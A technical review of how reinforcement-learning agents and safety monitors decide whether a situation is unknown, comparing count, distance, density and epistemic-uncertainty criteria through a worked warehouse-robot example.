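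With modest numbers for a warehouse (100 cells, 50 steps of planning, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1), the R-max formula requires $8 \times 10^{15}$ trials of each action in each cell, while the robot's entire training log has 10,000 steps. The bound has to hold for the worst possible MDP, and the claim in both papers is only that $m$ grows polynomially, so it can still be enormous. Anyone who builds a monitor on counts therefore has to choose $m$ by judgement. The warehouse example will use $m = 10$, which is lenient because it allows an error of 0.43 in an estimated probability.

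### What counts as the same state

With $m = 10$, the ramp (event B) is unknown because the log contains only 3 visits to it, and the dock edge (event D) is known because the log contains 500. Calling D known is correct in Kearns and Singh's sense, since the agent has ample data about what happens at the edge, but it does not mean that the edge is safe.

The verdict on the repainted cell (event A) depends on whether colour is part of the state:

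| Event | Visits if a state is a cell | Verdict | Visits if a state is a cell and its colour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repainted cell | 400 | Known | 0 | Unknown |
| B: ramp | 3 | Unknown | 3 | Unknown |
| D: dock edge | 500 | Known | 500 | Known |

The counting rule does not specify which description to use. Both E3 and R-max assume that the agent always recognises the state it is in, so whoever defines the states must choose the description.

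A finer state description makes more of the world count as unknown. If the designers divide a one-square-metre cell into 10-centimetre squares, its 400 visits are spread over 100 squares, an average of 4 each, so most of a familiar cell falls below the threshold. Adding the robot's heading or speed to the state has the same effect.

Whether the dock edge, D, counts as unknown can also depend on which log the engineers use to count visits. A robot that has learned to avoid the edge might never go there in a recording of the finished policy, like the one Haider and colleagues used, and D would then be unknown.

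### Seeking out the unknown or handing over control

R-max plans with a model in which trying any unknown state-action pair leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward, $R_{\max}$, at every step from then on. The best plan in this model therefore often leads directly to an unknown pair. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that over $T$ steps this plan either comes within $\alpha$ of the best achievable average reward or tries an unknown pair with probability at least $\alpha/R_{\max}$. E3 instead computes an exploiting plan, as if unknown states gave no reward, and an exploring plan, as if only unknown states gave reward. The agent follows the exploring plan when the exploiting plan falls short of the best achievable return.

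Seeking out the unknown is sensible if the agent can recover from what it finds, but a robot that falls off the ramp can't go back and try again. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results interesting mainly for environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, also divide states into known and unknown, but their agent responds to the unknown in the opposite way. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), needs a baseline policy that is safe but performs poorly, such as a hand-written controller:

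1. Imitate the baseline policy. Whenever a state is farther than $\theta$ from everything in memory, store it together with the baseline's action.
2. For each new state $s$, find the nearest stored state. The new state is known if $\min_i d(s,s_i) \leq \theta$, where $d$ is the straight-line distance, and unknown otherwise.
3. In a known state, take the stored action with a little random noise added, which may turn out to be an improvement.
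4. In an unknown state, give control to the baseline policy until the agent is back in known territory.
5. After an episode that went nearly as well as the best so far, add its unknown states to the memory.

The known region grows as the agent explores around its edges. It can also shrink, because the algorithm deletes the least-used cases when the memory is full. Places the agent has visited then become unknown again. In a simulated car-parking task where the memory could hold 207 cases, the car was driving almost entirely from memory after 40 to 50 trials. It had hit nothing by then in either of the two runs that García and Fernández show.

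They set $\theta$ to the average distance between consecutive states in a run of the baseline policy, and warn that a wrong value can lead to damage by labeling an unknown state as known. They also assume that damage occurs only in unknown states. This assumption is reasonable while the memory contains only safe runs, but it would fail with the warehouse log, which has 500 visits to the dock edge.

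Even if the memory holds only safe runs, a dangerous state just past a boundary can count as known. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5 metres and the robot has driven safely 0.2 metres from the edge of a sheer drop. A position 0.2 metres beyond the edge is only 0.4 metres from a stored state, so it counts as known. García and Fernández assume that nearby states have similar optimal actions, which is false at the edge of a drop.

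### What a distance depends on

The ramp is known by distance but unknown by a count with $m = 10$. The robot has been there 3 times, which is fewer than 10 but enough for a logged state to lie close by. Measuring the distance to the tenth-nearest logged state brings the distance definition closer to the count. Since the robot has visited the ramp only 3 times, that state must lie somewhere else, and the distance to it will be larger.

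A distance also depends on the units. Suppose a state consists of the robot's position in metres and its battery charge in per cent. A robot 2 metres outside its usual aisle is at a distance of 2 from its training data, while a robot in its usual aisle with a charge 10 points below anything in the log is at a distance of 10. If position is measured in centimetres instead, the first distance becomes 200 and the order reverses. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, object to straight-line distance for this reason and because it ignores how much each variable matters to the task.

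García and Fernández acknowledge that the distance measure suits only some problems, and they chose tasks where other researchers had already used it successfully. Their value of $\theta$ for car parking is 0.01, although the car moves half a metre per step, so they must have rescaled the coordinates. The difficulty is greater with camera images. Fresh paint across a whole floor changes far more pixels than a small obstacle does, so the harmless change lies farther from the training images than the dangerous one.

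### Counting when no state repeats

An agent with a camera may never receive exactly the same input twice, which makes exact counts useless. Bellemare and colleagues proposed a substitute, the pseudo-count, in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). It requires a density model, which assigns each state $x$ a probability $\rho(x)$ based on the states seen so far. Training the model on $x$ once more gives a new probability $\rho'(x)$. The probability hardly changes if the state is familiar, but rises by a large proportion if it is rare.

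To convert the rise into a count, suppose the model worked by counting, with $\hat{N}$ visits to $x$ out of a total of $\hat{n}$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho'(x) = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}.$$

Solving these two equations for the count gives

$$\hat{N}(x) = \frac{\rho(x)\,\big(1-\rho'(x)\big)}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}.$$

For the ramp, with 3 visits in 10,000 steps, $\rho$ is 0.0003 and $\rho'$ is 4/10,001, so the formula returns 3. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also gives a shorter approximation, equivalent to $1/(\rho'/\rho - 1)$, which returns 3.001 here. Like R-max, agents that use pseudo-counts for exploration seek out the unknown. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) describes a version in which the agent earns a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat{N}}$. Before scaling, the bonus would be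 0.58 at the ramp and 0.04 at the dock edge.

A pseudo-count can distinguish two states only if its density model does. Suppose the model cannot distinguish the ramp from the flat cell at its foot, which has 97 visits, and divides their joint probability equally between them. The ramp's probability is then 0.005, one more visit raises it to 0.00505, and its pseudo-count is about 100. A robot that has been on the ramp 3 times would treat it as thoroughly familiar. The counts generalise across states if the model does, which Bellemare and colleagues present as useful. This helps exploration, because the agent need not visit every variant of a room, but it could prevent a safety monitor from raising an alarm in a state the agent has rarely visited.

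*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) stresses that the model must also learn more slowly as it gathers data. Suppose instead that each visit to $x$ closes a fixed 1% of the gap between $\rho(x)$ and 1. The formula then reduces to $\hat{N} = 99\,\rho(x)$, so no pseudo-count can exceed 99, however long training lasts. The dock edge gets 5% of all visits, so its pseudo-count would settle near 5 and it would count as unknown despite its 500 visits.

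The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cruder method that converts each state into a short code and counts how often each code occurs. States with the same code share a count, so if the code leaves out colour, the repainted cell still has a count of 400 visits.

Random network distillation uses two neural networks and no density model. One network, $f$, has random weights that never change. The other, $\hat{f}$, is trained to match the output of $f$ on the states the agent visits. The novelty score of a state is the squared error between the two outputs, $\|\hat{f}(s) - f(s)\|^2$, which tends to be small in states the agent has visited often and larger elsewhere. Because $f$ always gives the same output for the same state, a door that jams at random does not keep the error high, as it can when the score is the error in predicting the next state.

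The score works only if $\hat{f}$ fails to generalise. In the extreme case where both networks multiply a number by a constant, $\hat{f}$ can learn that constant from a few states and then match $f$ everywhere, so no state scores as novel, however far it is from the training data. Real networks extrapolate less perfectly, but their error away from the training data depends on their architecture, training and input scaling. By choosing these, the designer implicitly chooses a measure of similarity.

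### Novelty and surprise

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that researchers on animal behaviour and machine learning have too often treated novelty and surprise as much the same, as everyday language does. Detecting novelty means checking memory in some way for an earlier encounter, whereas surprise is a mismatch between an expectation and what happens. The two are connected because expectations come from experience, but an event can be unexpected without being new.

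When the familiar door that jams one time in ten jams again, the event is mildly surprising but not novel. Reaching the ramp is novel but unsurprising if the robot's model correctly predicted that the next cell would be a ramp. The transition criterion of the previous section therefore measures surprise, while counts and distances measure novelty. Random network distillation also measures novelty by Barto and colleagues' distinction, because its score is the error in predicting a fixed function of the present state rather than an event.

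*Novelty is not surprise*, a study of people making sequences of decisions, separates surprise from novelty in a similar way. Surprise is how unexpected the next state is, given the current state and action, while novelty is how rarely that state has occurred, whatever the person expected. Using a learning model that included both, the researchers found that people used surprise to adjust how fast they learned and novelty to decide where to explore. Although this evidence is about human behaviour, it suggests that an artificial agent might also need separate responses to surprise and novelty.

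Surprise has more than one definition, and the choice affects how a detector treats randomness. Barto and colleagues describe Bayesian surprise, which Itti and Baldi proposed. It measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs before and after. Compare a slip on the wet cell, after 400 visits without one, with a jam at the door, after 40 jams in 400 approaches. In both cases, assume that the robot began by treating every rate as equally plausible:

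| Event | Negative logarithm of its probability | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Slip on the wet cell | 6.0 | 0.42 |
| Jam at the door | 2.3 | 0.011 |

The slip scores less than three times as high as the jam on improbability but almost forty times as high on Bayesian surprise, because the robot learns hardly anything about the door from another jam. Bayesian surprise therefore addresses the complaint that a transition detector flags ordinary randomness as a change in the environment, although the alarm still comes only after the slip.

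### Novelty relative to an observer and a task

Researchers have tried to define novelty in general for open-world agents, which have to cope with changes that nobody specified in advance. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, defined it as a situation that violates the explicit or implicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *NovPhy* (2023), a test suite for physical reasoning, reports this definition and a hierarchy from the same programme, which sorts novelties into objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. Unlike the two schemes in the previous section, the hierarchy covers event E, since a new delivery bay is a new goal.

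Other definitions identify novelty by the change or by its effect on the agent's plan. According to *NovPhy*, Langley (2020) treats novelty as a transformation of elements in the environment. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) defines it as a set of new entities, properties, states and operators that the agent cannot work out from what it knows, and assumes that these make the agent's plan fail. Under this definition, the harmless paint in event A would not count as a novelty, because the robot's plan still works.

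Boult and colleagues object to any definition that generates novelties from a list of transformations. A list of worlds and permitted transformations is itself a closed world, they argue, so it must leave something out. The objection is sound for a definition meant to cover everything. A benchmark has to generate its test cases somehow, though, and Boult and colleagues accept that such a list can be consistent with their own approach, which tests whether a given situation is novel. For the state of the world, the test is

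$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_{\mathcal{T}}(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w.$$

Here $\check{w}$ is the new state and $E_t$ contains every world state the agent has experienced up to time $t$, whether or not it remembers them. $D_{\mathcal{T}}$ measures dissimilarity for the task $\mathcal{T}$, and $\delta_w$ is a threshold. García and Fernández's rule has the same form and uses straight-line distance as the measure.

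The test makes novelty relative to an observer, because $E_t$ belongs to one agent. The ramp is novel to this robot but not to one that trained on ramps. Novelty is also relative to a task, because two distinct states can have a dissimilarity of zero if their difference is irrelevant to the task. The repainted cell can be the same as before for a delivery robot but is new for a robot that inspects floor markings.

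Boult and colleagues apply a second test of the same kind to what the agent can observe, and a third that depends on whether the agent itself registers anything new. The three tests can give different results. A change in the world that doesn't change the observations is an imperceptible novelty. The wet cell is an example if the dissimilarity measure compares single camera images. A faux novelty is an unfamiliar observation of a familiar world, caused for example by a transmission error. An ignored novelty is one in the world or in the observations that the agent fails to register, and it may be harmless.

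Someone must choose the dissimilarity measure and the thresholds before the framework can be used to identify novel events. Boult and colleagues say that each choice gives a different theory of novelty, and that every task has infinitely many such theories. For CartPole, a simulated cart and pole, they put two worlds in the same observed state, apply the same action and compare the next states. This comparison measures what Barto and colleagues call surprise.

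They then tested an agent that assumed the original physics in worlds with different physics. Within broad limits, changing gravity, the length of the pole or the force of the push did not affect the agent's performance, but a constant sideways force on the cart reduced it. To separate such cases, Boult and colleagues add a measure of regret, the agent's loss minus the loss it would have had with the best action. They note that nobody can know the risk of an unknown item in advance, so a regret score is available only after the agent has acted.

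## Defining the unknown by probability density

Under the density criterion, engineers fit a probability density $p$ to the training data, choose a threshold $\lambda$, and classify a situation $x$ as unknown if $p(x) \leq \lambda$. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe a common method, which is to choose $\lambda$ so that the known region contains a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%.

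On a floor divided into cells, the model can be the share of logged steps in each cell. This share measures how unusual a situation is, while a visit count measures how much evidence the agent has about it. With a threshold of 0.1%, the ramp (event B) is unknown because it has 0.03% of the steps. If the engineers train the robot for 1,000 times as long and its habits stay the same, the ramp will have 3,000 visits, far more than the 10 that made a state known in the previous section, but it will still be unknown because its share will still be 0.03%.

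### Three ways to estimate a density

When states are continuous, there are no cells to count. A kernel estimate instead places a small bump on each of the $n$ logged states $x_i$ and averages them:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{n\,(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The bumps in this version are Gaussian, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of each bump, which strongly affects the density estimate. Suppose the log has 3 visits to the ramp and 97 to a flat cell 1 metre away. With a bandwidth of 0.2 metres, the density on the ramp is 3% of the density at the flat cell. With a bandwidth of 1 metre, it is 63%, because the bumps from the flat cell spread onto the ramp.

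A simpler method fits one Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Its density falls as the squared Mahalanobis distance grows:

$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf{T}}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu).$$

The Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations, so it is the same whether the log records position in metres or centimetres. But a single Gaussian has only one peak. If a robot spends equal time in two aisles, 5 metres to either side of a shelf, the fitted density is highest inside the shelf, where the robot has never been.

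Deep generative models are neural networks that learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, and many of them also provide a density. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models give only an approximation or a bound. A normalising flow gives an exact value for its own model. It is an invertible network $f$ that converts each input into a point of standard Gaussian noise, and its density is

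$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the log density of the noise point. The second, called the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

### Whose data the density describes

A density can model the states the finished policy visits, everything the agent did during training, or a dataset that someone else logged. As with counts, this choice can change whether the dock edge (event D) counts as known. The edge is known under a density fitted to the complete training log, but unknown under one fitted to a recording of a finished policy that stays away from it. The second density gives the more useful alarm here, but it would also flag a harmless aisle that the policy avoids because the route is longer.

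Mittag and colleagues fit their detectors to 30 runs of the finished policy. A density fitted this way is out of date as soon as the policy changes. Suppose the old policy took the north aisle on 999 runs in 1,000 and the south aisle on one, and a retrained policy does the reverse. A detector fitted to the old policy would flag nearly every run, although nothing in the warehouse has changed.

The reference data can also come from an expert. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) uses a flow trained on expert actions to score each action that an agent proposes. The flow runs backwards from the action to a noise point, and the squared length of that point is the score. The method then compares the score with those of $n$ expert examples that were not used in training, and computes

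$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of expert scores at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

If 2 of 99 expert examples score at least as high as the proposed action, the value is 0.03. An action can therefore be unknown because it is unlike what the expert does, even if the agent has taken it thousands of times.

### The same situation in different coordinates

Let $x$ be the robot's speed as a fraction of its maximum, and suppose its density in the training data is $p(x) = 2x$ between 0 and 1. A speed of 0.2 has density 0.4, and a speed of 0.9 has density 1.8. For the known region to contain 95% of the probability, the density threshold must be about 0.45, so the speed of 0.2 is unknown.

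Another engineer records the stopping distance instead, also as a fraction of its maximum. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so $y = x^2$. The density in the new coordinate is

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|dy/dx|} = \frac{2x}{2x} = 1.$$

Both situations now have density 1, as does every other, and no threshold can separate them. The two logs contain the same information. (A change of units has no such effect, because it multiplies every density by the same constant and preserves their order. Only non-linear changes can reorder situations.)

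Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the data has a positive density everywhere, some invertible change of coordinates will give each point almost any density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Both results hold even when $p$ is known exactly.

One of their examples needs no change of coordinates. They generate an image in which about 1 pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. The white pixels look like the anomaly, but they have the same density as the black ones, because their colour values fill a volume only a thousandth as large. (The paper prints the white share as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities it reports require $1/1001$.)

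Le Lan and Dinh base their argument on the principle that, with unlimited data, an invertible change of coordinates should not change whether a situation counts as unknown. One could reply that good coordinates contain knowledge about the task, and that an engineer who records speed has chosen it for a reason. Le Lan and Dinh would accept much of this, but they object that people who use density detectors seldom state or defend their choice of coordinates.

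They favour dividing $p$ by a second density, $p_{BG}$, which describes where abnormal inputs are expected. The ratio $p/p_{BG}$ is the same in all coordinates because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. With a background that is uniform in speed, the ratio at a speed of 0.2 is 0.4. In terms of stopping distance, $p$ is 1 and $p_{BG}$ is 2.5 at the same point, so the ratio is still 0.4. A plain density threshold is equivalent to a threshold on this ratio with a uniform background, so choosing the coordinates means assuming that unknown situations are equally likely everywhere in them.

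The share of steps in each floor cell is a probability rather than a density, so changing the coordinates does not change it. It does depend on where the designers drew the boundaries between cells.

### High density where samples almost never fall

For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the log density is

$$\log p(x) = -50\log(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2.$$

The density of a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions is highest at the origin. A random sample has a squared distance from the origin of about 100, so its log density is about 50 lower, which makes the origin denser by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Yet samples typically lie at a distance of about 10, and the chance of one falling within 5 of the origin is about 1 in $10^{15}$. This happens because density is probability per unit of volume, and in 100 dimensions there is far more volume around distance 10 than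 near the origin.

If a communication fault replaced the reading from each of a robot's 100 independent sensors with that sensor's long-term average, the result would be the most ordinary input possible under the density criterion. The problem is smaller for an agent with few inputs. In 8 dimensions, the origin's log density is only 4 above the average, and the log density of ordinary samples varies by about 2.

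Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose testing for typical inputs instead of dense ones. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their score is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. An input is now suspicious if its density is unusually low or unusually high. In the 100-dimensional example, the origin scores 50 on its own, while ordinary samples usually score below 10.

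### Likelihood failures in image models

The typicality test was a response to a result from 2018. At the time, many researchers expected to detect foreign inputs by the low likelihood (density) that a generative model would assign them. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits in favour of the foreign images.

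Other types of generative model and other pairs of datasets showed the same problem, but training on house numbers and testing on CIFAR-10 did not. In Glow, most of the difference in likelihood came from the volume term. But flows with a constant volume term also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, so that term cannot be the whole cause.

In a case described in the 2019 paper, a model trained on images of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, though the model never generated one. If a robot's camera failed and sent black frames, those frames might therefore pass a density check.

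The typicality test detected foreign data in several of these cases, but Nalisnick and colleagues also found pairs of datasets where its success varied drastically between generative models. The test assumes that the inputs in a batch are independent. Successive steps of a robot's run are correlated, so an agent would have to test single inputs or batches spread over time. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the test to single images and reports significant gains.

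Another response, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), attributes the failure to background statistics, which can dominate an image's likelihood. It divides an input's likelihood by its likelihood under a separate background model, which improved detection on images and genetic sequences. As with Le Lan and Dinh's ratio, how well this works depends on the choice of background.

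Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reviews the literature and lists the mismatch between density and typicality, errors in the fitted model, and low-level image features that many datasets share. These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance may depend on the data.

### Where density-based detection stands in 2025 and 2026

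*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better density models will not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, whether $x$ is out-of-distribution depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and a density model estimates only the denominator. In the paper's simplest example, known and unknown data come from Gaussians with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. A perfect model of the known data has an AUROC of 0.86. A terrible model, with its mean moved far to the left, has an AUROC of 0.92 because it ranks points by how far to the right they lie.

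The terrible model does well because of where the unknown data happens to be. If that data had mean −2, the terrible model's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the perfect model's would still be 0.86. So the example is a weak reason to prefer bad models, but it shows that no density model can be best for every kind of unknown. Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real image features, where detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse.

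Bomatter and colleagues keep the flow and drop the likelihood. Their method converts an image back into noise and tests whether its thousands of values look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian:

1. Compare the distribution of the values with the Gaussian bell curve, using the Anderson–Darling statistic.
2. Compute the power spectrum of the values. Independent noise has a spectrum whose standard deviation equals its mean, and correlated values push the ratio above 1.
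3. Express both results as percentiles of what ordinary images produce, and use the higher one as the score.

They report better detection than likelihood, typicality and a third density-based method across pairs of image datasets. The approach needs many values per input, so it would have little power on a robot state of 8 numbers. Le Lan and Dinh's exchange of two points also applies to it. Two flows can both turn the training data into perfect Gaussian noise and still map the same foreign input to different points, so whether that input is flagged as unknown depends partly on which flow training finds. Another recent paper, *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), still describes generative models as worse at detection than dedicated discriminative ones.

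Likelihood seems to work better for detecting anomalies in data with fewer dimensions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested plain flow likelihood on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. Its average AUROC was 0.86, the highest of 14 methods, against 0.84 for the next best. They attribute this to the data having fewer dimensions and to its features being less correlated than neighbouring pixels are.

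The claim that the likelihood failure is "rare" depends on a definition of failure that is hard to meet. Most rival methods must beat the likelihood, and each of those that do must beat it by more than a set margin, so a single rival with a smaller lead is enough to rule out a failure. On one dataset the likelihood had an AUROC below 0.5, and this still did not count as a failure. The averages do not depend on this definition. They suggest that density is a more reasonable choice for a robot that receives a short list of measurements than for one with a camera, although a robot's position and speed at successive moments are more closely related than the rows of most tables.

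### Unsupported actions in offline learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions itself. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$. The unknown is mainly an action that the dataset does not support in a given state. The agent still estimates a value for such an action, but no logged outcome corrects the estimate. Training favours actions with high estimated values, so it tends to select those whose values are overestimated. Some methods address this by penalising actions on which an ensemble of models disagrees, and others use the density of the data.

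Density-based remedies differ in how closely they tie the agent to the dataset. Under a density constraint, the new policy has to choose actions in roughly the same proportions as $\pi_\beta$, and a penalty such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence enforces this. A support constraint only excludes actions that the behaviour policy hardly ever took. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the permitted set as

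$$\{a : \pi_\beta(a \mid s) > \epsilon\}.$$

Penalizing a policy for departing from the logged action probabilities can discourage actions that are rare but good. Suppose the logged robot turned left at a junction 99% of the time, right 1% of the time, and never reversed. Turning right is worth 2 units of reward more than turning left. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight $\alpha$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $\pi_\beta$ is the logged policy and the advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average. For $\alpha = 1$, the robot turns right only 7% of the time, because right turns were so rare in the log.

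*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a support-constrained rule that divides by $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$, which removes the effect of how often each action appears in the data. The policy is then proportional to $e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}$ for every action in the data. Under this policy the robot turns right 88% of the time and, as with the other policy, never reverses.

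The support constraint gives the better policy if turning right is better. But if the log contains 300 visits to the junction, the estimate for turning right rests on only 3 trials, and Hoeffding's inequality puts an estimated probability within only 0.78 of the truth at 95% confidence. The density constraint keeps the robot from turning right whether the action is good or was just lucky three times.

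*ReFORM* (2026) proves that a Kullback–Leibler constraint is more restrictive than a support constraint, and notes that the Wasserstein distance, another popular penalty, cannot keep a policy inside the support. *LASER* (2026) also warns that such penalties may fail to prevent unsupported actions or may limit improvement, depending on the distance used.

In theory, the support is every action with a probability above zero. Neural density models usually assign some probability to every action, so in practice an action counts as inside the support if its density exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. This is the density criterion applied to actions, and for continuous actions it again depends on the coordinates. Which actions exceed $\epsilon$ can depend on whether the log describes braking by force or by stopping distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two densities is the same in either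 case.

*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a threshold during training, so that its value estimates are unbiased for actions with density above $\epsilon$ and too low for those below. *ReFORM* builds the limit into the policy instead. A flow learns to turn noise from a bounded region into logged actions, and the agent can choose only the noise, so its actions stay approximately within the support.

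Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, apply a density to predicted states as well. Their agent trains partly on steps that a learned model of the environment generates. From each predicted reward they subtract a multiple of

$$\tanh\big(\max(\tau - \log p(\hat{s}',a),\,0)\big),$$

where $\hat{s}'$ is the predicted next state and $\tau$ is the threshold. Steps above the threshold incur no penalty. A log density 1 below it gives 0.76 and one 3 below gives 0.995, so anything clearly outside the data gets nearly the same penalty. This cap is useful because the scale of $\log p$ varies widely between kinds of density model.

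One of their tests used medical data, in which most patients are stable and cases of insufficient treatment are rare. Across their experiments, better detection of unfamiliar steps generally led to better policies when the environment's dynamics were stable. When the dynamics were uncertain, the heavier penalties produced by a poor density estimate worked better. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the environment model's error is small wherever the data is dense. That assumption is plausible for a log from an unchanged environment, but it is false on the wet floor.

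### The ramp and the wet floor

The density criterion flags event B whether the ramp is sound or has a loose plate, because the event's frequency is 0.0003 in both cases. But the alarm comes early, as soon as the robot's position or camera image shows that it is on the ramp.

The wet cell in event C looks the same as on a dry day and still makes up 4% of the log, so the density criterion does not flag it as unknown. A density fitted to whole transitions would flag only the slip itself, as the transition criterion does.

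Sensor delay has a similar effect. Mittag and colleagues replaced each observation in a recording with one from up to 10 steps earlier. Every delayed observation was an ordinary state that the agent had been in, so a density over single states had nothing unusual to detect. A warehouse robot with this fault would steer by where it had been a moment earlier, though each reading would look normal.

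## Defining the unknown by the agent's own uncertainty

Under the epistemic criterion, a situation is unknown if the agent is uncertain about it in a way that more data would reduce. This uncertainty depends on the log, the assumptions built into the agent before training, and how the agent generalises. A situation can therefore be unknown to one agent but not to another with the same log.

### A posterior over possible environments

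In the Bayesian form of the criterion, the agent starts with a prior $P(\mathcal{M})$, which assigns a plausibility to every possible MDP. The training log $\mathcal{D}$ turns the prior into a posterior,

$$P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathcal{M})\,P(\mathcal{M}).$$

Each MDP in the posterior implies a value $Q_{\mathcal{M}}(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. One measure of the unknown is how much these values vary:

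$$U(s,a) = \text{Var}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[Q_{\mathcal{M}}(s,a)\big].$$

The variance is high when the MDPs that still fit the log predict different outcomes for the action. An agent can also keep a posterior over value functions without modelling the environment.

The chance of slipping in a single cell is simple enough to calculate exactly. Assume again that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After $k$ slips in $n$ visits, the posterior has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

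$$m = \frac{k+1}{n+2}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}.$$

The ramp (event B), with no slips in 3 visits, has a $\sigma$ of 0.163. The cell in event C, with no slips in 400 visits, has a $\sigma$ of 0.0025. A third cell, where the robot slipped on 200 of 400 visits, would have a $\sigma$ of 0.025, so a threshold of 0.05 makes the ramp the only unknown place of the three. The third cell is unpredictable but known, like the door that jams on one approach in ten.

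This criterion also differs from the density criterion. In the previous section's longer training run, with 3,000 visits to the ramp, $\sigma$ would fall to 0.0003 if the robot never slipped there. The ramp would then count as known, although it is still unknown under the density criterion.

### Splitting total uncertainty in two

The other common measure is mutual information. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $\theta$ the unknown parameters of the model, $p_\theta$ the prediction that those parameters give, and $H$ the entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. Then

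$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls this split standard for OOD detection. According to *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026), the mutual information $I(Y;\theta)$ measures how much the predictions would change if we knew the correct parameters. It also equals the average Bayesian surprise of the next outcome. For the three places above, in bits:

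| Slips in visits | Standard deviation | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 3 (ramp) | 0.163 | 0.722 | 0.601 | 0.121 |
| 0 in 400 (event C) | 0.0025 | 0.0251 | 0.0236 | 0.0015 |
| 200 in 400 | 0.025 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.0018 |

The standard deviation differs tenfold between the two places with 400 visits, but the mutual information is almost the same. A threshold on standard deviation may therefore mark only one of them as unknown, even when a threshold on mutual information treats both the same.

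*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that variance can also miss a disagreement completely. Suppose one model predicts that the robot will end up 1 metre to the left or 1 metre to the right, with equal chances, and an equally plausible model predicts that it will go straight. Both predict an average sideways displacement of zero, so the variance between their averages is zero. But the mutual information is 1 bit, because a single outcome would show which model is correct.

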